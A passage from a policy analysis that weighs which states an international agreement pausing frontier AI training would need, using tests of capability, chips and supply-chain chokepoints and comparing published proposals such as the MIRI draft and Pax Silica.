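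The Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan also did not sign, so the signatories lacked lithography, its optics, and most advanced fabrication and packaging. The same Chinese article, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign within days. But on 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still reported only nine partners. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU governments had objected beforehand to vague definitions and to risks to their freedom to regulate.

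Pax Silica, the group behind the declaration, has a wider membership. The United States started it in December 2025 to secure the supply of minerals, chips and energy for AI. The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security". By June 2026 the members included the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. Every chokepoint in the table is therefore represented, and Taiwan takes part without the members having to settle its status. Bean also reports that critics call the group non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States.

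One of its projects could help inspectors. The State Department has invited bids for a system, starting in Panama, that would verify shipments cryptographically and compare cargo manifests with customs declarations. It might catch discrepancies like the one between China's and Malaysia's records of server trade. The department proposed spending up to $50 million on the system, but Bureaucracy Times could not confirm by mid-November that anyone had won the contract (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026).

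Pax Silica's purpose is a harder problem for drafters than its lack of binding rules. Its members want to depend less on China and protect their technology from rivals. China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by criticising closed and exclusive circles in AI, and Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of blockading the supply chain. But a restraint agreement that included China would need the same suppliers to promise to withhold chips and equipment from any state that broke the limits, including the United States.

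## Which states each criterion brings in

The table applies the five tests to eight candidates. Each cell gives the result at a strict setting, then at a loose one. A question mark means the public evidence is inconclusive.

| Candidate | Lag: within 12 / 24 months | Largest run: over 10^25 / 10^23 FLOP | 325,000 H100-equivalents: installed / with planned sites | Frontier lab: owns one / hosts its head office | Chip supply: sole supplier / one of a few |
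|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes (DeepMind) / yes (DeepMind) | Yes (DeepMind) / yes | ? / probably | No / yes | No / no |
| EU | ? / ? | Yes / yes | Probably / yes | No / yes (Mistral) | Yes / yes |
| UAE | ? / ? | No / yes | ? / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Saudi Arabia | ? / ? | Yes / yes | ? / yes | No / no | No / no |
| India | ? / ? | No / no | ? / yes | No / no | No / no |
| Japan | ? / ? | No / yes | ? / probably | No / no | No / yes |
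| South Korea | ? / ? | No / yes | ? / yes | No / no | No / yes |
| Russia | ? / ? | No / yes | No / no | No / no | No / no |

The results marked "DeepMind" hold only if Google DeepMind counts as British, and the result marked "Mistral" holds only if Mistral, a French company, counts as a frontier laboratory. The laboratory test is based only on where a laboratory has its head office, because the chip test already covers data centres.

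The EU is the only candidate that passes most of the strict tests, and only when its members are counted together. Its qualifying training run was French, its lithography machines are Dutch, and no single member is known to have enough chips. Under the loose versions of the tests, the UK passes four, Japan and South Korea three each, and Saudi Arabia and the UAE two each. India qualifies only through its planned data centres, and Russia only through a training run that costs a few hundred thousand dollars.

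Five of the eight states, including South Korea and Japan, are not confirmed to meet any criterion at its strict setting. Drafters who used only strict settings would leave out South Korea and Japan, whose companies could do more than most to help or hinder enforcement.

Most entries in the lag column are question marks, but testers could fill them in quickly. Under Epoch AI's scores and look-back rule, a state's best home-trained model now needs about 153 points to be within 12 months of the leader and about 136 to be within 24 months. The 24-month threshold rises to about 142 on 17 December, two years after OpenAI released o1.

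The evidence is indirect until somebody runs the tests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in June that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to the American leaders than intelligence agencies had expected. The article was mainly about hacking ability and did not put Japan's lag in months. A Counterpoint Research index, described in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*, ranked the Middle East as the most mature region in "sovereign AI" in early 2026, with the UAE first within it. The index ranks national programmes, and a mature programme can still produce models well behind the frontier.

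The tests also add two places that are not on the list. Taiwan passes the strict supply test more clearly than anywhere else. Malaysia might pass the chip test if the minimum were lower, because the Singaporean company Megaspeed has data centres there with Nvidia chips.

Malaysia's government may not know who is using such chips. Its trade minister asked Washington for the names of chip customers and told parliament that the authorities lacked proper records of them, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Two weeks earlier, CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) reported tighter American chip restrictions on Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. A government without such records could sign a restraint agreement in good faith and still be unable to carry it out.

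### When an outsider is dangerous

Passing a test does not make a state necessary. An outsider endangers the agreement if it can reach the restricted capability before the agreement ends and before the members can stop it:

B < A and B < D + S

B is the time the outsider needs to build the restricted system, A is the agreement's duration, D is the time members take to detect the attempt, and S is the time they then take to stop it. All four run from the day the outsider starts, which in this example is the first day of the agreement.

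Suppose a three-year pause bans any model more capable than the leader's current one. The frontier has been gaining 14 ECI points a year, so an outsider with a 12-month lag has about 14 points to make up, and one with a 36-month lag has about 42. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that members need either 18 months to respond to an attempt to build a banned model (6 to detect it and 12 to stop it) or 30 months.

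| Outsider's lag | Points gained per year | Time to build | If members need 18 months | If members need 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 14 | 12 months | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| 12 months | 7 | 24 months | Stopped in time | Dangerous |
| 36 months | 14 | 36 months | Stopped in time | Stopped in time |
| 36 months | 21 | 24 months | Stopped in time | Dangerous |

The second and fourth outsiders are equally dangerous, although one started three times as far behind. A lag test would treat them very differently.

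The length of the pause matters most when members cannot stop the outsider, perhaps because it has nuclear weapons and ignores sanctions. The third outsider needs the full three years, so in that case it is harmless during a three-year pause but dangerous during a four-year one. A short pause can therefore succeed with fewer states than a long one.

A state whose own models are 36 months behind can download an open-weight model that is only about 8 points behind the leader. It would reach the restricted level in two years if it could improve that model by 4 points a year, or in four years at 2 points a year. The download doesn't give it chips or people who know how to train the next model, so its progress might be very slow. But its own published lag would still be a poor measure of the risk. Drafters could judge that better from its chips and researchers, and they would want members to stop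 releasing the weights of stronger models.

### How suppliers change other states' times

South Korea and the Netherlands matter mainly because they can change B for somebody else. An outsider with 20,000 H100-equivalents running at 40% utilisation would need about four years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP, which is longer than the pause. If a supplier outside the agreement sold it another 100,000, it could finish in eight months. The sale would make the outsider dangerous even if the supplier trained nothing itself.

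Suppliers can also shorten D by sharing their sales records and shorten S by stopping deliveries. Chips that reveal their own location would also help with detection. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) reports that American policymakers increasingly favour location verification as a way to detect smuggling.

A chip's location does not reveal who is using it. The researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that a company can build a data centre anywhere and use it remotely from its home country. Members would also need the host's customer records, which Malaysia lacks.

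### The UK, the Gulf, Japan and South Korea

An agreement that limited only training could start without the UK, because DeepMind's researchers would need chips to continue their work outside Google, and the members could refuse to sell or rent them any. British consent would matter from the start only if the agreement also restricted research.

The UAE is a more urgent case. If G42 has received its full first allowance, it has almost 90,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about eleven months, less than the 18 months in the example. Recruiting a team and running the preliminary experiments would add to that time, and if they took a year, the members would have time to intervene.

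Further deliveries would shrink the margin. G42's reported share of the UAE's import quota is 100,000 chips a year. If these were all current GB300s, they would add about 250,000 H100-equivalents annually and take G42's total past 325,000 in roughly a year. The agreement might survive without the UAE if members stopped deliveries now, but it would be much less safe if deliveries continued for another year or two.

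Much the same applies to Saudi Arabia, since its company Humain received the same first allowance as G42 and Aramco has already trained a model above 10^25 FLOP. The war in the region has not removed the problem. Alexander finished an optimistic assessment of the Gulf states in late February, and *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026) upheld its main point in April. Epoch AI expected that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz would slow data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, but would probably not derail the worldwide build-out.

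Japan and South Korea are harder to do without because of what they supply, though neither is known to have the chips for a quick run of its own. Korean memory could shorten an outsider's build time, and a Japanese ban on photoresist exports could help members more quickly stop a violator that makes its own chips. American export rules could make up for the two countries' absence at first, provided Washington kept enforcing them.

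### Russia

Sergey Boyarsky, who heads the information policy committee in Russia's lower house, told its members in July 2026 that China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the AI race. He was presenting a law that distinguishes "sovereign" models, which a Russian company has developed entirely itself, from "national" ones, which may use foreign open-source parts. Few Russian models would count as sovereign. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main ones and found that all except Sber's GigaChat are built on Qwen, from China's Alibaba, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). GigaChat, which its developers said was inspired by DeepSeek-V3, failed rather basic tasks in the tests.

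Yandex, Russia's largest search company, says it trained its assistant starting from Qwen's weights instead of random ones because this cut training time by about a factor of ten. Its business customers also use Chinese models directly. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Qwen and DeepSeek handled nearly 35% of the tokens on Yandex's platform in the first half of 2026, compared with 54% for Yandex's own models.

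Russia's main obstacle is getting chips. Grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, and Nvidia can now use network delays to work out which country a chip is in and block those in Russia. Russian companies have a combined AI hardware budget of $1.5–2.5 billion, enough for 50,000 to 83,000 H100-equivalents at an assumed $30,000 each, if they could find sellers. Russia's data centres draw a total of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, about as much as xAI's campus near Memphis, and utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new ones.

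These figures allow a rough estimate of B. Suppose Russia imported 2,000 servers in 2024, each with eight H100s. Its 16,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months, but a run of 10^27 would take five years, so Russia could not break a three-year pause that covered only the largest runs. It could still easily exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, since about forty of these servers could complete a run of that size in 90 days.

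Gateway House, an Indian think tank, is more impressed. It argues that sanctions have made Russia self-reliant, citing GigaChat, YandexGPT, a home-grown neuromorphic chip and an AI market worth $6.3 billion in 2025. But market size is poor evidence that a country can train frontier models, and bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* (2026) values the domestic market for AI software at only $318 million. Russian companies are using more AI, and their consumption of cloud GPUs rose sixfold in a year, but the GPU they used most was Nvidia's A4000, a workstation card.

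Russia has military AI, but CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that the country has left the frontier race to others and concentrates on applied systems. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* similarly finds that Russia is years behind in building models but can field automated lethal weapons with smuggled parts. An agreement on frontier training would leave most of Russia's military AI untouched, which might make it easier for Russia to sign.

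If Russia did not sign, members would have trouble forcing it to comply. Russia is already under heavy sanctions, and nobody is likely to bomb a data centre in a country with thousands of nuclear warheads. S would therefore be long. That might attract a developer fleeing the limits elsewhere, despite Russia's shortage of power and chips. Russia could also steal a restricted model, in which case its slow progress in training would not matter.

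China has more influence over Russia's access to advanced chips than any treaty clause would. To Vima's *Putin wanted AI supremacy* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis showing that China and Hong Kong's share of Russia's imports of GPUs and other advanced parts rose from 22% in 2021 to 92%. Many of these parts were presumably Western designs shipped through China and Hong Kong, because CSIS found that China itself supplies less than 9% of the AI-enabling components in the Russian systems it studied. Beijing could close this route regardless of who designed the parts. If China joined and enforced the limits at its own border, the agreement could probably do without Russia for several years. If China stayed out, its absence would be a bigger problem than Russia's.

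### India

India has trained no known model above 10^23 FLOP, which puts it behind Russia on past training, but its prospects are much better. It faces no embargo, and Europe 2031 lists three Indian sites, of 3, 1 and 1 gigawatts, among the announced projects. With OpenAI's 2025 mix of chips, these would hold about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) counted at least five AI computing hubs in India, one more than in Japan.

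The date of the agreement therefore matters more for India than for any other candidate. On the public evidence, India's B is long today. Once Reliance's Jamnagar site opens, planned for 2027, India could finish a run of 10^27 FLOP in under a month. It would still need a team that could design the run, but it could hire one, and many Indian researchers abroad might be willing to return.

India could also host AI work for foreign developers. The US government could order American companies to shut down their Indian data centres, but it has no such authority over Reliance, whose customers might include a laboratory that had left a member state to escape the limits. The agreement would need the Indian government to refuse permission for such work or to admit inspectors.

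Pressure is unlikely to achieve that. India has nuclear weapons and a market that few governments would want to lose, and it still refuses to sign the test-ban treaty. Making the restraint agreement's entry into force depend on India would repeat that treaty's mistake.

But India imports its advanced AI chips, nearly all of them American designs, and Huawei has few to spare. Members could offer India a steady supply of chips for inspected data centres and refuse to supply others. India's signature on the San Francisco Declaration suggests that it values access to American technology. An early offer would be most likely to succeed, since India will need the members' chips less once it has equipped Jamnagar with them.

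An agreement signed soon could therefore begin without Russia or India. Russia depends on China for hardware, and India depends on the United States. The two founders, China and the United States, would both have to control their exporters for as long as the pause lasted.

### Who would sign for the EU

In April 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* approved the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding treaty on AI. The EU joined without its 27 member states because it has exclusive power to conclude an international agreement that may affect common EU rules, and the convention overlaps heavily with the AI Act. MLex's *EU’s signature of world’s first AI treaty faces delay amid deadlock* described an earlier clash between the Commission and national governments over who had the power to sign.

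Member states keep responsibility for national security under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The convention and the AI Act both exclude it, and under the decision, the Commission must not take any position on national security uses of AI when the convention's members meet.

A restraint agreement could hardly exclude national security, since a state could then exceed the limits by giving the work to its defence ministry. It would also cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, because those are the systems a limit on training is meant to stop. The convention mostly exempts such work, as the European Commission (2025) explained when proposing that the EU join.

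The decision leaves the division of powers in future AI agreements to be settled case by case. A restraint agreement would most likely be mixed, meaning that the EU and its member states would all sign it. The EU's signature would cover commercial models, which the AI Act already regulates, and the member states' signatures would cover military and intelligence work.

That could be slow. If each of the 27 had a 98% chance of ratifying within a year, independently of the others, the chance that all did would be only 58%. Drafters could avoid the wait by letting the agreement take effect for Europe once the EU and a few named members had ratified. The Netherlands and Germany would be on that list for lithography, and France for its laboratory and its planned computing power. Europe 2031 expects France to own 37% of the continent's AI computing power by 2031, or nearly 8 gigawatts, more than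 the whole Abu Dhabi campus. France also has nuclear weapons, so a French military project would be about as hard to stop as an Indian one.

An EU signature would not cover Norway, which is not a member but is forecast to have as much AI computing power as Germany in 2031.

The EU wants 27 votes in the AI convention's governing body, one for each member state. If it cannot get them, the Commission should propose that the member states join the convention as well. The EU would have a weaker case for 27 votes in a restraint agreement whose council members could each veto decisions, because one veto blocks a decision as effectively as 27.

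### Middle powers acting together

Several states that fail the tests separately might pass as a group. They would do well on the chip test because their chips can be added together. Countries other than the United States and China together host between 2 million and 3.6 million H100-equivalents, more than the 1.3 million needed to compete year after year, but much of that is not theirs to use. ITU reports that American and Chinese companies operate over 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. If the other countries controlled only a tenth of the computing power on their soil, they would have 200,000 to 360,000 H100-equivalents, close to the 325,000 needed for a single run of 10^27 FLOP.

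Lag and past training runs cannot be added across partners in this way. A partnership's best model is the best that any partner has, so on its first day the partnership would look no more capable than France. It would not meet either test until it had trained a model of its own.

Abecassis and colleagues think that such a partnership could reach the frontier. They project that in 2028 the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion and the leading training run $6.6 billion, while the EU has already committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure. These projections extend past trends and could easily be too low. Researchers might be easier to attract than they used to be, because the number moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

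Others doubt that anyone is serious about it. Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, complains that EU institutions turn grand ambitions into badly underfunded research grants, and that nobody has worked out how to protect a project from both American coercion and an impatient public. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that middle powers cannot match the United States or China across the whole AI supply chain and should not try to do everything themselves. Existing ventures are modest. *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, April 2026) presents the Canadian developer's expansion into Europe as part of the rise of middle powers in AI. Project Tapestry, which aims to pool chips, data and researchers across countries, had reached only a planning workshop when AI Productivity's *AI Alliance Launches Project Tapestry to Build Frontier AI Through Global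 Coalition* described it.

A pause would make the partners more likely to succeed, because the most expensive part of their plan is keeping up with a moving frontier. If the leaders stopped at their 2026 level, the partners would have to catch up only once. Based on projections by Abecassis and colleagues, the partners would then need a cluster worth $5.7 billion instead of $20.6 billion. The project could succeed within a three-year pause, though it looks hopeless in an open race.

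According to the memo, the partners would still in practice need American chips, which the United States could refuse to sell them. But a partnership that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could retaliate, as no single importer could, by withholding chipmaking machines and memory from the American supply chain.

Drafters can treat states as one candidate as soon as they share chips, staff or unreleased weights for training. They would also do well to bring in the EU early. Among the likely partners, it has the largest public budget, the only well-known laboratory and the lithography monopoly. Without it, the others would have little to pool except money and plans.

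## Whom current proposals include, and in what role

Most published proposals choose members by power, alliance or form of government rather than by any measurement, so their lists differ from one another and from those the five tests produce.

### Who is in at the start

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues would make the two leaders, the United States and China, the only initial members of its Executive Council. The council could later admit states with significant power or specific leverage over AI development, which could mean either a large country or one that controls a chokepoint. Scher and colleagues leave the choice to negotiators, but they warn that the permanent members of the UN Security Council and other rich or well-armed states will join only if the agreement suits their interests. Russia could therefore ask for a seat even though it passes hardly any of the tests.

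The best argument for starting with these two is that no agreement can work without both, and that together they could probably bring in nearly everyone else. To draw other states in, MIRI describes in a separate post how members would get access to shared computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer members would get help with the cost of monitoring. Outsiders would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and members would ban imports of outsiders' AI services. MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key players alongside the two leaders, and calls it vital that states with very large numbers of chips join.

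MIRI's draft accepts, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military operations against facilities developing superintelligence. Even a nuclear power's data centres can be attacked. Ukrainian drones have damaged three belonging to Russia's Yandex, according to *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026). But Ukraine was already at war with Russia, and few members would start a war to stop a training run.

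Finke assumes that the NATO members and China sign, while some states with much less capability stay outside. The assumption is deliberately pessimistic, to test whether an agreement could survive with capable outsiders. Finke thinks it more likely that every state able to house frontier development would sign. NATO members have the advantage of already making security decisions together, but the alliance is a poor match for the AI supply chain. It includes Albania and Montenegro, which have no known frontier laboratory or chokepoint, and leaves out Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

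The plan in Amodei's September essay starts with companies in democratic countries, which would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. The United States and other democracies would also try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance. These steps need not happen strictly in order. In November, Amodei summed up the global part of the plan as American coordination with China on AI safety, with export controls kept in place.

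This approach is attractive because democracies could start before anyone has worked out how to check what China is doing. The companies with the leading models are all American, so limiting them would mainly require action by one government. The other democracies matter more for enforcement. The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which hold all the foreign chokepoints described earlier, are democracies, so choosing members by form of government happens to include them.

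Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would have an open membership list. A state could import advanced AI chips only if an International AI Agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Membership would depend on conduct, and access to chips would give states a reason to join without threats. Belfield points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each product controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

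Such a rule would work best on the Gulf states and India, which import their chips. It would have less effect on China, which makes some of its own, and almost none on the United States unless foreign suppliers were willing to cut it off. Belfield also expects the agency to grow out of a network of AI safety institutes run by the United States and its partners, so China might well see the agency's certificate as American permission.

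The table compares the eight candidates with these starting lists. It omits the MIRI draft's council, which none of the eight would join at first. Amodei names no countries, so the column for his proposal shows which candidates are democracies.

| Candidate | Finke's assumption | Amodei's democracies | Belfield's network (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU | 23 of 27 members | Yes | Yes |
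| UAE | No | No | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | No | No |
| India | No | Yes | No |
| Japan | No | Yes | Yes |
| South Korea | No | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | No | No | No |

The Gulf states are missing from every column, although the UAE may soon have enough chips for a very large training run. Any of these groups would need to make the UAE an early offer.

### What other governments have asked for

Governments outside the two leading states have mostly asked for oversight, without proposing a limit on training. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway led a joint appeal for mandatory testing before release and shared reporting of serious incidents (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The appeal also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

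Leaders of twenty countries and the European Commission initially signed the call. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries a day later. Of the eight candidates, only the UAE and the EU, through the Commission, were on the original list. The Netherlands and Germany signed, but Japan and South Korea did not. The UAE's signature suggests that it is at least willing to discuss verification, though letting inspectors into G42's data centres would be a much larger step.

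Later that week, France's Emmanuel Macron and Finland's Alexander Stubb pressed for stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), from the Future of Life Institute. Aguirre, who heads the institute, wants every country to license AI companies, halt the most dangerous work and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. Countries could do this without agreeing on a membership list. But exclusion from foreign markets would not stop a government that wanted a powerful model for its own use.

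In November, France and five other states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits them to a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. Including companies can secure commitments from developers whose government is reluctant to join, as OpenAI and Anthropic signed although the US government did not. However, Google did not sign, and the six governments cannot make an American company keep its commitments in the United States.

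The UK was not among the first signatories of either text. Three days after the Paris declaration, it and Norway issued the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), which covers computing power, defence, AI security and international governance.

The emphasis on testing reflects what these governments can control. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer. Such a jurisdiction cannot regulate how models are created, but its market or influence gives it some power over how companies deploy them. The UK would meet this definition only if Google DeepMind did not count as a frontier developer hosted there.

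Middle powers could go further and sign a binding agreement among themselves without waiting for either superpower. Their main leverage would be the chokepoints in the chip supply chain. The United States could, however, pressure them one at a time. The partners could agree on heavy penalties for leaving, but South Korea, for instance, would still have to weigh those against its dependence on American military protection.

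Forethought gives middle powers nearly the opposite advice. It expects American companies to develop superintelligence and suggests that the UK, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan bargain with the US, which needs their help to beat China. A supplier that followed this advice would be helping one side to race, and could hardly promise to cut off that side if it broke a limit.

### Few members or many

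Scher and colleagues want many states to follow the limits but few to control them. Under their draft, any developer planning a training run in the monitored range would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French company would have to let officials from its main rivals' governments inspect its training code, and France would have no vote on the rules. The council could invite France to join its debates, but that might not satisfy a nuclear-armed state with its own AI laboratory for long.

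A large membership also has practical benefits. MIRI points out that even harmless outsiders cost money to monitor, and that a member could secretly move its research to one of them. Researchers could move there too. The monitoring burden would be greatest at the start, when the fewest members would have to watch the most outsiders.

The argument for a small council is that extra members slow decisions, which is true mainly when each member has a veto. The MIRI draft requires every council member to consent to a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice. China and the United States could therefore each block inspections on their own territory, and a third member could do the same.

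The draft bases its inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the default. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member council vote against it within twelve hours. The suspected state has no vote, so it would need 31 others to vote against the inspection, and a large council therefore makes obstruction harder.

Drafters can also give more states a veto over loosening the limits than over tightening them. Blocking a tightening could leave members exposed to a new danger, whereas blocking a loosening only keeps existing limits in place for longer. This would give more states a real say without slowing the response to an emergency. However, it would disadvantage members that wanted the benefits of more capable AI sooner, and the two leaders might refuse to give others that power.

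### Whether a democratic bloc restrains or races

Amodei argues that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. How much of that time democracies could gain alone depends on their lead. Suppose they are L months ahead, slow to a fraction f of their normal speed, and China continues at full speed. Then

months until China draws level = L / (1 − f)

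progress given up by then = (1 − f) × L / (1 − f) = L

With a seven-month lead, the average since 2023, democracies would stay ahead for fourteen months if they advanced at half speed and for seven if they stopped. Either way, China would catch up after they had delayed their own progress by only seven months. The delay could be longer if China's progress depends heavily on American models, because China would then slow down too.

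Democracies would therefore need a longer lead or China's participation to gain a year or two. Mahmood reports that American policymakers want to extend the lead by up to two years before negotiating. They hope closing loopholes in export controls would persuade Beijing to accept a deal before its position gets worse. But the estimates for open-weight models suggest their lag is growing by only two or three months a year. At that rate, extending the lead by two years would take eight to twelve years. Tighter controls might shorten that time, but the bloc would be racing in the meantime.

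Mahmood doubts that a deal between unequal powers would work, because past arms-control treaties succeeded between equals or when the weaker side concluded that it could not win. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a partial counterexample. It limited Japan's battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the American or British total, but Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes a pact that requires neither equality nor trust. The two governments would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, and on which kinds of development would then slow or pause. Wagman accepts that verification cannot be perfect, but wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences serious enough, that neither side would try to cheat. A democratic bloc could offer China such a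 pact without first lengthening its lead.

A bloc restrains AI development only if it limits its own companies. The White House accord of September was a poor start. Its terms were to press ahead, project optimism and self-police, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). The supply-chain pact Pax Silica sets no limit on training either. If governments adopted it, Amodei's plan would restrain American companies before China joined. Keeping export controls is consistent with that, because they slow the growth of unmonitored computing power in China. But if the controls stayed, China would gain only American restraint by joining, so its government would need strong evidence that the restraint was real.

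### Roles instead of ranks

Much of the dispute over numbers assumes that every member needs the same duties and votes. In a tiered agreement, a state's duties would depend on what it could do to help or harm the limits. The Paris declaration accepts the principle, since it makes everyone involved in AI responsible according to their role. Applied to states, the five tests could assign roles like this:

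| Role | What qualifies a state | Main duty | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | A recent home-trained model close to the leader, or the chips and staff to build one | Keep its developers within the limits and declare their training runs | Limits on its rivals and a say in changing them |
| Host | Enough chips for a restricted run, or a frontier laboratory's researchers | Admit inspectors and keep closed sites shut | A steady supply of chips |
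| Supplier | Control of a chokepoint | Report sales and refuse to supply violators | Compensation and a vote on enforcement |
| Other member | None of these | Keep large unmonitored clusters off its territory | Computing power for approved uses |

One state can have several roles. The United States is a builder, a host and a supplier. The Netherlands would join mainly as a supplier. The UAE would begin as a host and become a builder if G42 gained the staff and chips to train a frontier model.

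Under this arrangement, unlike a uniform treaty, a state that wanted chips without limits would insist that it was only a host. Every member should therefore accept the limits on training, even if it seems unlikely to reach them, and its role should determine only its extra duties. Suppliers could also object that they were giving up sales to enforce limits on other countries' laboratories, which is why the table includes compensation.

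The United States has already tried sorting countries into tiers, with poor results. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided buyers of American AI chips into three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including the UK, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, could buy the chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most of the world, including India, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, fell in between, with a basic limit of about 50,000 H100s per country through 2027, which approved companies could exceed.

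The rule split the EU, with ten members in the top group and seventeen in the middle one. A data centre in Poland would have faced limits that one in Germany would not, despite the single market. The Trump administration announced the rule's repeal in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. The Commerce Department said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

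Those tiers mainly reflected how much the United States trusted each country. A government in the middle group could raise its limit through an arrangement with the United States, but the rule set no test for joining the top group. The most trusted countries had the most freedom, whereas in a tiered restraint agreement the most capable states would have the strictest duties, and each state could check the published test that determined its role. That might make the tiers easier to accept, though hosts would still resent inspections if builders did not face them. A new administration would also find it harder to cancel a treaty than an American regulation.

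### Changing the list

States will gain and lose chips, laboratories and chokepoints, so an agreement needs a way to change their roles. The simplest is a review on fixed dates, but a state near the threshold would know when the review was coming and could delay a chip delivery until after the count or keep some of its chips in another country. Finke sees a similar problem with an agreement that expires on a set date, because developers could prepare for the end of the limits and lobbyists would know when to press governments.

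The threshold should also depend on the time between reviews. The minimum of 325,000 H100-equivalents suits reviews every 90 days. With annual reviews it would have to fall to about 80,000, because a state would have a year to finish a run of 10^27 FLOP between counts. Under the MIRI draft, members would update their registers of large chip clusters at least every 90 days, which would suit the higher figure. For non-members, the reviewers would have to rely on intelligence and suppliers' records.

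An automatic trigger would respond faster, for example by making a state a host as soon as its chips passed the threshold. Governments could avoid the trigger by stopping just below the threshold or dividing the chips among companies. Others might cross the threshold on purpose to gain influence, so crossing it should add duties but not votes. The trigger also cannot bind a state that has never joined, because treaties bind only states that consent to them, but it could require members to stop selling chips to that state.

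A vote can handle changes that nobody foresaw, such as a training method that needs few chips. But members may vote to protect an ally or trade one state's admission for another's. If the United States and China both had to agree to any new council member, each could keep out the other's allies. Leaving the decision to experts would not remove the politics. Finke notes that experts and governments may weigh the risks differently, and that companies would work hard to meet any condition that affected their business, whatever its purpose.

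The safest combination is probably a trigger that takes effect at once and a vote that can reverse it. Emergency changes in the MIRI draft instead lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. If a new host's duties continued until a majority voted to remove them, a single government friendly to the host could not block inspections. A majority could also correct a mistake in the data.

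States can also leave the agreement. Finke suggests four months' notice, so that members can respond if an outsider starts to catch up. The MIRI draft would require a departing state to spend twelve months helping to disable its large chip clusters. This longer period guards against a state joining to get chips and then leaving with them, but it works only if the state keeps admitting inspectors after deciding to leave. Members could reduce the risk by delivering chips in small batches and stopping as soon as a state gave notice.
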